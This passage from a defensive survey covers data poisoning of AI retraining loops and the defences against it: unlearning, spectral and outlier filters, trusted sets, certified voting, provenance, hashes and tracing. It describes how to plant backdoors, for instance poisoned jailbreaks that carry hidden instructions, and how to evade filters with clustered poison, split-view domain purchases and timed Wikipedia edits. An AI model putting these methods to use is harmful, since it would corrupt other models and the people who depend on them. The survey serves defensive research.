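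Training directly against the unwanted behaviour was much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, which didn't need to contain the trigger. A hundred examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. The same approach almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But developers can only do this if they know or guess what the backdoor does.

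Clean training does not dependably remove backdoors. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained to leak data kept their backdoors through thousands of clean examples, though this clean training was much shorter than the Llama model's. Souly and colleagues cite two other studies with mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues (2024), gibberish backdoors survived the later stages of chatbot training, but most jailbreak backdoors did not. In Hubinger and colleagues (2024), backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

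Retraining may also fail to remove the effect of the poisoning if the poisoned records stay in the collection, because the next version trains on them again.

### Unlearning the poison

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. The usual purpose is privacy, but developers could also use it to remove poison without retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. Each method was given a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a developer would rarely have. None could undo every type of attack tested, even with a fairly large computing budget.

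One of their tests could help a developer check whether unlearning has worked. The researchers add random noise to some training examples and keep a copy of the noise. Training leaves a faint trace of it in the model. To find the trace, they calculate which small change to each original input would most increase the model's loss, and compare that change with the stored noise. After perfect unlearning, the change should match the stored noise no more closely than it matches new random noise. The noise hardly affects accuracy, so a remaining trace is harmless in itself, but it shows that the model still depends on data the developer tried to remove.

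Later studies also found that unlearning is unreliable. In *MUBox* (2025), the success of unlearning against poisoning varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. When the number of wrongly labelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even with clean data, models that had undergone unlearning recognised slightly altered versions of the removed examples more often than models retrained without those examples.

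A developer who finds only some of the poisoned examples may not be able to remove their effect, even by retraining from scratch. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, put a small white patch on 1% of a set of training images and gave those images a wrong label. Removing 80% of the poisoned images and retraining did not remove the backdoor. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 poisoned ones. Most of the unlearning methods also failed, since they are designed to imitate retraining on the remaining data.

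One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed this backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It weakens selected parameters of the trained model, which also lowered accuracy noticeably. It failed completely when the researchers had instead swapped labels between two classes. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. These methods could serve as a temporary repair while a developer looks for the remaining poisoned examples.

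### Going back to an earlier version

A developer can also return to a version of the model from before the attack and retrain it without the poisoned records. The old version can go into service immediately, although it won't recognise attacks that have appeared since. To choose the right version, the developer has to know when the first poisoned record arrived, which requires tracing the effect back to the records that caused it. They also have to find nearly all the poisoned records added later, or retraining will bring the problem back.

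By the time the developer deletes the attacker's examples, the poison may have affected other records. If a poisoned detector labelled new data, its mistakes remain in the collection, as do any variants that a language model wrote from a poisoned jailbreak. The developer would also have to delete the variants and relabel the new data with a detector that never trained on the poison.

Training the largest language models from scratch is so expensive that reliable unlearning would be very valuable. Jailbreak guards are much cheaper to replace. Anthropic built one in 30 to 40 minutes, so the main difficulty with a guard like that is finding the poisoned records.

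## Filtering a collection of attacks before retraining

If developers could find the poisoned records before training, they wouldn't have to make the model unlearn them or go back to an earlier version. Many filters try to remove poison by discarding records that seem unusual. That works badly for a collection of attacks, because developers keep the collection to learn about new attacks, which are unusual by nature, so the filter may discard the first example of a new jailbreak and keep many copies of an old one.

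Outlier filters rely on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones, and filters that use a trusted set rely on somebody having checked a few examples correctly. Statistical tests with a guarantee rely on clean data keeping the same distribution. Two other methods look for different signs of poisoning, but both missed some of it. Reject On Negative Impact measures how much each message harms a small spam filter, and the language model that screened stored jailbreaks looked for hidden instructions.

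### Distance and spectral signatures

The simplest outlier filters measure distance. One kind calculates the average of each class and discards the examples furthest from it. Another discards examples that are far from their nearest neighbours. The reasoning is that an example resembling the clean data can hardly change the model, so a poisoner has to use examples that lie far from the clean data.

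In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for wrongly labelled training images that an attacker had marked to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. They couldn't detect these images from the raw pixels, but they could from a trained network's internal representations. The small mark predicts the label so well that the network learns to emphasise it, which moves the representations of the marked images away from those of the rest of their class.

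The defender first trains a network on the whole training set, including any poison. Then, for each class, the defender:

1. takes *R*(*x*), the list of numbers that represents each example *x* in one of the network's later layers, and subtracts the class average *R̄*;
2. finds *v*, the direction in which these differences vary most (their top singular vector);
3. gives each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²;
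4. removes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

Finally, the defender trains a new network on what is left.

A small group far from the rest adds a lot of variation along the line between the two groups, so *v* points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups reliably if

‖*μ*_clean − *μ*_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/*ε*

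Here the two *μ*s are the groups' average representations, *ε* is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The proof requires the averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart if 1% is. The filter may still work at smaller distances.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The filter usually left fewer than ten of them. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining.

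The filter also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, which is encouraging for a class as mixed as "attack". But cats and dogs each made up half of that class, whereas a new kind of jailbreak would be a small group far from the other attacks. The filter looks for that pattern, so its score wouldn't distinguish the new jailbreak from poison.

The filter removes examples even when none are poisoned. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Even if 250 of these are poisoned, the other 3,500 are clean. In a collection of attacks, the clean records it removes would mainly be those that look least like the known attacks.

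Poison with correct labels is harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which 100 of the 800 images in a class were poisoned. The researchers ran the filter on only that class and let it flag 135 images. For most of the class pairs they tried, it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. The network represented these images much like the clean ones.

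Researchers are still developing the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where backdoors could succeed 100% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### Attacks designed around the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who plan for the filter. They tested five outlier filters, which measured:

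- distance from the class average;
- distance from the class average along the line between the two classes' averages;
- the loss of a model trained on all the data;
- distance from the main directions in which the data varies;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker added poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the clean ones and had to raise the error rate no matter which filter the defender chose.

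To get past some of the filters, the attacker put the poisoned examples close together, so that none was far from its neighbours. The model is also more likely to fit a cluster than scattered examples, and the cluster shifts the data's main directions of variation towards itself. Koh and colleagues proved that, against the linear classifiers they used, copies of two points, one in each class, can have any effect that the same number of scattered points can, as long as the filter's limits stay fixed and meet a mild condition on their shape. Adding a little random noise to the copies stops the defender from simply deleting duplicates.

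Clustering the poisoned examples doesn't get them past the filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data can barely move an average. But because the averages barely move, an attacker who knows the clean data can predict which examples these filters will accept and choose the most harmful of them. In a fast version of this attack, the attacker trains a decoy model that makes many mistakes, then calculates which poisoned examples would make the defender's training produce a similar model. Against a spam filter, this took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%, while a more direct search took almost five hours.

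| Dataset | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples added | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten digits) | 13,007 | 390 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

The spam filter went from misclassifying one email in 33 to almost one in four. The digits were much safer, and earlier work had proved that two of the distance filters protect them well at low poisoning rates. The two text collections have more features than training examples, while the digits have far fewer, which may explain part of the difference.

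Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, so a real attacker would probably do less damage. The filters still helped, because without a limit on distance from the class average, the attacker could have changed the model almost arbitrarily. The researchers also found that increasing regularisation, which limits the influence of any one example, can make the model more vulnerable because it becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points.

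Clustering is a particular problem for nearest-neighbour filters in a retraining loop because proliferation generates many similar variants of each jailbreak. A poisoned jailbreak and its hundred variants are each other's nearest neighbours, so a filter that runs after proliferation would probably accept them. If the filter runs before proliferation, a poisoner can send ten similar copies, which the filter would keep while discarding a genuine new jailbreak that looks isolated because it was caught only once.

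Later work has mostly confirmed that outlier filters are easy to evade. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes this criticism and proposes EPIC, which tracks how each example would change the model during training and drops those that are isolated from the rest, so it still penalises unusual examples. Other researchers use examples that a person has checked.

### Comparing records with a trusted set

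With a trusted set, the defender can check whether a record resembles examples whose status is known. Earlier methods needed between 100 and 10,000 verified clean images, and one mistake among them could ruin the result. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a single poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 made one detector worse than random guessing.

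Han and colleagues use only 22 verified examples, consisting of two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisoned images. If a trusted set contains only clean examples, the defender has to treat every departure from them as suspicious. The defender can use confirmed poisoned examples to learn which departures matter, so this approach should suit a collection of new attacks better than a clean-only set would.

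A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. The researchers instead train a network in advance on CIFAR-100, a separate collection, to place images of the same kind close together. SAGE then uses this network to compare each training image *i* with each verified image *j*:

poison score of *i* = Σ exp(τ × *s_ij*) × *g_j* / Σ exp(τ × *s_ij*)

Both sums run over the verified images. The similarity *s_ij* is at most 1, *g_j* is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and τ controls how much the most similar images count. SAGE removes image *i* if its score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images, two of which are poisoned, scores 2/22, or 0.09. If τ is 13, one of the values the researchers report, an image reaches 0.5 when its similarity to the two poisoned images is about 0.18 higher than its similarity to the clean ones.

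The researchers tested SAGE on three attacks that each used 500 poisoned images among 50,000 to get one chosen photograph misclassified. These are the results for gradient matching with a limit of 16/255:

| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN (removes images whose label differs from their neighbours') | 225 | 39 | 10% |
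| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% |

EPIC stopped the attack as often as SAGE but discarded 40% of the training set. For each of the three attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the data, although 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. When SAGE was used against gradient matching, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95% to 90%, and the other defences lowered it by a similar amount.

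SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks that use correctly labeled examples, cutting their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Three of these attacks were also tested against two outlier filters, one of them a newer filter related to the spectral one, and still succeeded 56% to 94% of the time.

A developer can use SAGE only after confirming some poisoned examples, so somebody has to notice the attack first. Han and colleagues point out that attackers could make their poisoned examples less alike, but they didn't test this. All their experiments used images.

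The trusted set also has to represent every kind of clean data. SAGE removed about 200 clean images when the researchers took two clean examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew the clean examples at random. A new kind of attack is like a class with no verified examples. If a poisoner also builds poisoned records from that kind of attack, honest examples of it may resemble the confirmed poison more than any verified clean example, and SAGE would remove them too.

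### Tests with a statistical guarantee

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that a certain kind of successful poisoning always leaves detectable evidence. Their Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on suspect data. Each model gives every possible label for an input a p-value, which is low if the label fits the input worse than labels usually fit known examples. The test looks for a label that is plausible under both models.

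Suppose both models receive an image of a car with a backdoor trigger on it. The clean model gives "car" a p-value of 0.60 and "cat" 0.01, while the poisoned model gives "car" 0.02 and "cat" 0.70. The test takes the lower p-value for each label, which is 0.02 for "car" and 0.01 for "cat", and then the higher of these two, 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, it flags the input because no label reaches the threshold in both models.

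For independent collections of clean data, the probability of such a disagreement is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)², where *ε* is the threshold. This is 9.75% when *ε* is 0.05. The bound requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. A successful attack always causes a disagreement, partly because Esfandiari and colleagues define success as requiring the attacker's label to be implausible under the clean model and every other label to be implausible under the poisoned model.

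The test was run on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that neither model had trained on. For a backdoor in CIFAR-10, it missed about 1.2% of the poisoned images and flagged about 1.6% of the clean ones. For gradient matching, it missed 9% and flagged 3%. The test classified new inputs in this experiment, so a developer would need an input that triggers the attack and would still have to find the training records responsible.

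The guarantee covers attackers who alter existing examples, but attackers of a retraining loop add new ones, which it doesn't cover. Attacks also change over time, so new records aren't exchangeable with old ones. If the old guard classifies a new jailbreak as harmless and the retrained guard correctly classifies it as an attack, the two models have no plausible label in common, so the test would report the successful retraining as poisoning.

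Simpler statistical checks can miss poison because they only detect changes in what they measure. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack on image generators that changes how often two features occur together. Suppose 1,000 portraits include 250 with glasses and a hat, 250 with only glasses, 250 with only a hat and 250 with neither. An attacker adds hats to 100 portraits with only glasses and removes the hats from 100 with only hats. There are still 500 portraits with hats and 500 with glasses, but 350 now have both. A check that counts each feature separately would find nothing, and checking every pair of 1,000 features would take almost 500,000 comparisons.

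### Votes among separately trained models

Certified voting limits the damage from poisoned examples without identifying them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into *k* parts and train a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding an example never moves another to a different part. Each model then votes on an input's label, and the label with the most votes wins.

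One inserted example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models classify a file by malware family. The leading family gets 180 votes, the runner-up gets 50, and the other 20 go to other families. In the worst case, each inserted example moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After 64 insertions, the leader still wins by at least 116 to 114. A 65th could produce a 115–115 tie. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers 32 alterations.

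The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker designed the poison or whether it looks normal. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

The method tolerates more poison the better each model learns from its small part of the data. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that over 500 insertions wouldn't change the answer for at least half the test images, but on CIFAR-10 they could guarantee this against only nine. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant gives each model more to learn from by training it on all the inputs but only its own part's labels.

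Proliferation increases the number of votes that poisoning can change because each variant is a separate training example. In Huang and colleagues' attack, 18 poisoned jailbreaks led to about 60 training examples, which could change up to about 60 votes. A developer could reduce this maximum to 18 by keeping all the variants of a stored jailbreak in the same part.

Voting has a serious drawback when attacks are rare, because each model trains on very few examples. If a developer divides 900 incident records among 250 models, each model gets fewer than four on average, or about one of each kind if the records cover three kinds of jailbreak equally. If the developer has caught only ten examples of a new jailbreak, at least 240 models train on none of them, and that majority decides the answer.

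This follows from the guarantee, which applies equally to poisoned and honest data. If 64 malicious records can't change an answer, neither can 64 genuine records of a new attack. Using fewer models gives each one more records to learn from but weakens the protection. With nine models, each would have 100 records, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only four inserted records.

Jailbreak guards can learn a lot from a few examples, so voting might work better for them than these numbers suggest. But if each guard took 30 to 40 minutes, as Anthropic's did, building 250 would take 125 to 167 hours of computing, and all of them would then have to check every prompt.

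A later version of voting, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), divides the data into smaller pieces and uses each in several models, which strengthens the guarantee. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is right, both kinds of voting are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. Every defence would then have to trade off resisting poison against learning from a handful of new examples.

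### What human reviewers can see

A human reviewer can recognise a wrong label, an email that contains a whole dictionary, or instructions that an ordinary jailbreak wouldn't include. Altered images are much harder to spot. Han and colleagues cite a test from *Meta-Sift* in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 poisoning attacks. When the attacker had changed the image but kept the correct label, the annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images. Reviewers might do better with text, where an attacker can't make a change too faint to notice.

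Such errors could also let poisoned images into trusted sets. In the attacks on single photographs, the 500 poisoned images made up 10% of one class. If reviewers missed 86% of them and made no other mistakes, about 9% of the images they approved in that class would be poisoned. SAGE needs two supposedly clean images from each class, and there would be about a one in six chance that at least one of the two from this class was poisoned. Han and colleagues assume a more careful inspection by experts, and they didn't test what happens when it fails.

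A reviewer who judges each record correctly on its own can still miss poisoned examples that have correct labels, such as the jailbreaks that open with a remark about a nursing exam. Software could help by listing the words and formats that are much more common in attacks than in harmless queries. The reviewer could then pick out those that have nothing to do with attacking a model.

Reviewers can also check the unusual records an outlier filter flags, instead of letting the filter delete them all, so that genuine new attacks stay in the collection. If a filter flagged 5% of 900 stored jailbreaks, a person would have only 45 to read. It makes sense to do this before proliferation, when there are fewer records.

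Koh and colleagues' clustered poison wouldn't be among the flagged records, so reviewers also need to read some records that look normal. If 18 of the 900 were poisoned, a random sample of 45 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one. If a reviewer recognised it, the developer could use that confirmed example to help find the rest.

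## Recording where each example came from

Provenance is the record of who supplied an example, when, by what route, and what the developer has done to it since. A reviewer who finds one poisoned example can use this information to search by sender or date for others from the same source. A filter that searches for similar text can miss them, because an attacker can make every example look different.

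### One record and its variants

Suppose a company stores a jailbreak that its monitor caught, and a language model writes variants of it. The company might keep these details about the jailbreak and one of the variants:

| Field | Jailbreak 412 | Variant 412-37 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Account 7731, opened two days earlier | Proliferation model, version 3 |
| Time | Received 5 March, 14:07, by the company's clock | Written 6 March, 09:30 |
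| Route | Public chatbot, then the output monitor | Generated from jailbreak 412 |
| Original content | Full prompt and answer | Full text as generated |
| Label and labeller | "Attack", from the reviewing model, version 6 | "Attack", copied from jailbreak 412, never checked |
| Later changes | A script removed an email address on 6 March | None |
| Used to train | Guard versions 14 to 17 | Guard versions 14 to 17 |

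In April, law students complain that the chatbot refuses their exam questions. Staff search the training set for similar questions and find variant 412-37, a harmless exam question labelled as an attack. Its record lists jailbreak 412 as its source, and that jailbreak contains hidden instructions like those in Huang and colleagues' attack. Account 7731, which sent it, also sent five other jailbreaks, and the six have 240 variants in total. The company withdraws all 246 examples and retrains from a clean version. It also relabels 900 newer prompts that guard versions 14 to 17 had labelled.

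Without the link between the variant and its source, staff might have deleted the exam questions and left the jailbreak in the collection, where it could produce more such questions at the next retraining. The contributor field would have helped less if the attacker had used six accounts. Staff could still have looked for jailbreaks that arrived by the same route in the same week, but they would have had to read each one. The labeller field is useful when labels come from outside, since it can show that several antivirus verdicts are copies of one mistake.

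Some existing tools keep records this detailed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes LIFEDATA, which stores successive versions of a dataset with information about the people who labelled it. Other proposals work at the level of whole datasets. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a statement of which datasets, code and settings produced a model. Such a statement could confirm which dataset went into guard version 14, but it wouldn't identify the sender of jailbreak 412.

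### What hashes and signatures can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from data. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the data. Developers can also include the hash of each log entry in the next entry, so altering an old entry makes all the later hashes wrong.

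Several groups have extended this to the whole of training. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, combine public logs with trusted hardware to record how a model was made, from its training data to its release. (Their system is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name.)

These methods show that a record hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but not that its author was honest or its label is right. All 18 of Huang and colleagues' poisoned jailbreaks would have passed these checks, because the attacker wrote the hidden instructions before the developer stored anything.

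*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that hashes solve. Large image collections such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, so anyone can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the person who trains on an image may not see what the compiler of the list saw. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten collections.

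If the list includes a hash of each original image, the download software can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Two of the ten collections already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them. The maintainers of six more added hashes after the researchers contacted them.

The check also discards images that were changed innocently, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Developers of a retraining loop can avoid this loss by storing each attack when they catch it. The hash then protects the stored copy from tampering by an intruder or a dishonest employee.

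Hashes don't help if the content is already poisoned when somebody calculates them, because they only show whether it has changed since. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. They could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot would reach a given article, so an attacker could vandalise the article just beforehand. They estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, ignoring obstacles such as limits on the number of edits.

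*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends a delay to counter malicious edits made just before a Wikipedia snapshot. If Wikipedia held back each snapshot and applied corrections from trusted moderators, waiting one day would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% after five minutes. Developers could hold back new incident records in the same way, but they would respond more slowly to new attacks.

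### Using time to limit an attacker

An attacker can open more accounts and send more records, but can't send them on a date that has already passed. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, use this limit to build a defence that works however many examples the attacker supplies. They assume that every example has a timestamp the attacker can't forge, and they measure an attack by its earliness and duration. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker sends examples from the start of March to the end of May and the developer collects data until the end of August, the earliness is six months and the duration is three.

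Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains one model per period on the data from the latest *n* periods. The latest *k* models then vote on each input. An attack with an earliness of *τ* periods can affect only the newest *τ* models, so the winning label is certain to survive if

votes for the winner among the older models ≥ votes for any rival among them + *τ*

The winner needs one extra vote if the tie-breaking rule favours the rival.

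Suppose a company trains a guard each month on that month's data, and the latest 24 guards vote on a prompt. The newest 20 classify it as an attack, and the oldest four classify it as harmless. An attacker who started within the last seven months can have influenced at most seven guards. Even if all seven votes were reversed, "attack" would still win by 13 votes to 11, though reversing an eighth would produce a tie.

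An attack that lasts *τ* months can affect at most *τ* + *n* − 1 models, because each month's data goes into training *n* models. Training each model on more months of data therefore weakens this guarantee.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on classifiers that sorted news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates and tested the classifiers on 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, the method guaranteed the right category for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. It hardly lowered accuracy, which was only about 54% without the method.

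One advantage of this defence for retraining loops is that a thousand variants of a poisoned jailbreak in one month's data affect only the models trained on that month, whereas each variant could change a vote under Levine and Feizi's method. Training also takes little compute, since the developer trains one new model per period and keeps the old ones.

But like Levine and Feizi's method, it slows learning from honest data. If a new kind of jailbreak appears and only the guards trained since then recognise it, 24 monthly guards would need 13 months to form a majority against it. Three guards would need two months, but with so few guards, even a unanimous vote would withstand only an attack that started within the last month. Old data can also seriously reduce accuracy when a subject changes quickly. In the headline test, a classifier trained on the latest month got 59% of world-news headlines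 right, but one trained on the latest 12 months got 26%.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer assigns timestamps. Malware authors can forge the date inside a file, so the developer has to use the time of receipt. If a jailbreak arrives in March and a language model writes variants of it in August, the variants need the March date. Otherwise, the attacker can poison August's data without sending anything that month. Self-labelling creates a similar problem, because a poisoned guard can mislabel prompts that arrive after the attacker has stopped. Wang and Feizi's experiment didn't involve generated variants or self-labelling.

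### Tracing a mistake back to its records

In the invented example, staff found the poisoned variants by searching for text like the blocked questions. When the poisoned records don't resemble the mistake they cause, the developer needs another method. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single misclassified input and repeatedly rule out groups of training examples:

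1. Estimate how each example affects the model's parameters, and split the examples into two groups with different effects.
2. Make the model unlearn one group by training it to be undecided about those examples.
3. If the model remains at least as confident in the wrong answer, treat the group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Split what remains, and continue until no further group can be ruled out.

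The researchers examine groups because an individual poisoned example usually has too little effect to measure. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall). In one test, about 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned. At the reported rates, the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean images. For a malware classifier trained on 600,000 files, tracing took just under an hour.

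An older approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's loss would change without a given training example. Shan and colleagues found that this method's precision and recall were below 69% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Influence functions may still be useful as a first step. For text-summarisation models, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) selects the top 20% of training examples by influence score, then checks them with a second filter.

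Shan and colleagues' method requires the complete training set, so a developer who has deleted old records may be unable to use it. The method also identifies only the examples, so the developer still needs provenance records to find out who supplied them. In federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, a tracing method can look for the participant responsible directly. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed one such method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*.

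### Tracing in language models

Newer methods trace a language model's behaviour back to training examples, with uneven results. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained a backdoor. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, a method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision. Methods that compared gradients (the changes each example would make to the model's parameters) did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

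*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace a code-completion model's insecure suggestions to poisoned training files. A language model first summarises what makes a suggestion unsafe. A search then retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks each one for the same flaw. The training set usually had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, so checking every file with a false positive rate of just 0.1% would wrongly flag 80 clean files, four times the number of poisoned ones. The search helps to avoid this by leaving fewer files to check. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy, including against attackers who tried to evade the method.

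They also assume that people report bad suggestions honestly, which is risky in a retraining loop. If a guard blocked a jailbreak, the attacker could complain that the prompt was harmless. If the developer believed the complaint and deleted the records responsible for the block, the next guard might let similar jailbreaks through. Somebody therefore needs to confirm that each reported mistake is real before tracing it.

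Tracing can be too imprecise on larger datasets to justify accusing anyone. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, developed a method fast enough to process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. Using models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, they tested whether the method scored the insecure examples higher than similar secure ones. For a randomly chosen pair, it did so 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model but only 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

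Such scores can still be useful for filtering. When the researchers removed the 20% of examples that scored highest for unsafe behaviour, one automated jailbreak attack succeeded up to 22% less often. However, this discarded nearly 188,000 examples. A high score is also poor evidence that a particular contributor was malicious.

A backdoor may also depend on a combination of examples rather than any single one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model can fail to learn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples alone, yet learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones that share their task and format. The clean examples help the model pick out the trigger as the feature that matters. A test that checks examples one at a time could therefore miss the poisoning. Provenance records would still let the developer remove all of one contributor's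 examples together.

### Shared collections of incidents

A developer who uses other organisations' incident records depends on those organisations' checks. MITRE (2024) launched an initiative for sharing information about incidents that involve AI systems in use. It wants to collect details such as the affected system, the attacker and how the incident was detected. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. According to SecurityWeek, an organisation that submits an incident is then considered for membership.

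Anonymity encourages companies to report embarrassing failures, but it also removes the contributor from the record. If recipients found a poisoned incident, they couldn't look for others from the same source. MITRE could solve this by giving each submitter a permanent code in place of a name, so that recipients could remove everything submitted under that code.

The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from anyone, and editors review them before publication. Its entries mostly rely on news articles. An editor can check that an article exists and describes an AI incident, but usually can't inspect the input that caused the incident.

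No clear public evidence shows that developers train models directly on either collection. Descriptions of incidents would make poor training data for a guard, because a guard must be trained on the attacks themselves. A developer might still use a description to write imitations of an attack, so a false report could influence training indirectly. MITRE's own case study of VirusTotal gave no source for its claim of poisoning, which is a reason to check such reports before using them.

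### What official guidance and law require

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends keeping a signed log of changes that can be added to but not edited, with a new signature from whoever makes each change. It also recommends that developers verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. The guidance applies the same security standards to user feedback as to other training data, so it covers retraining loops.

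The guidance also includes the caveat that metadata about who made a piece of content can't establish whether the content is true. Other parts are harder to apply to a collection of attacks. One recommendation is to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, but new jailbreaks have no authoritative source except the people who write them. Another is to remove statistically unusual data before training, which would often remove new attacks.

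The NSA and its partners also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is doubtful for detectors, because a patient attacker can shift a detector slowly and a genuine surge of new malware can change the data suddenly. Their advice to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data is also unreliable, given the results of Souly et al. and Clarke et al.

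None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues doesn't impose duties either.

Articles 10 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage how they collect, label and update data, and where it comes from. It doesn't explicitly require them to identify who supplied each example, so documenting the origin of a whole collection might be enough to comply.

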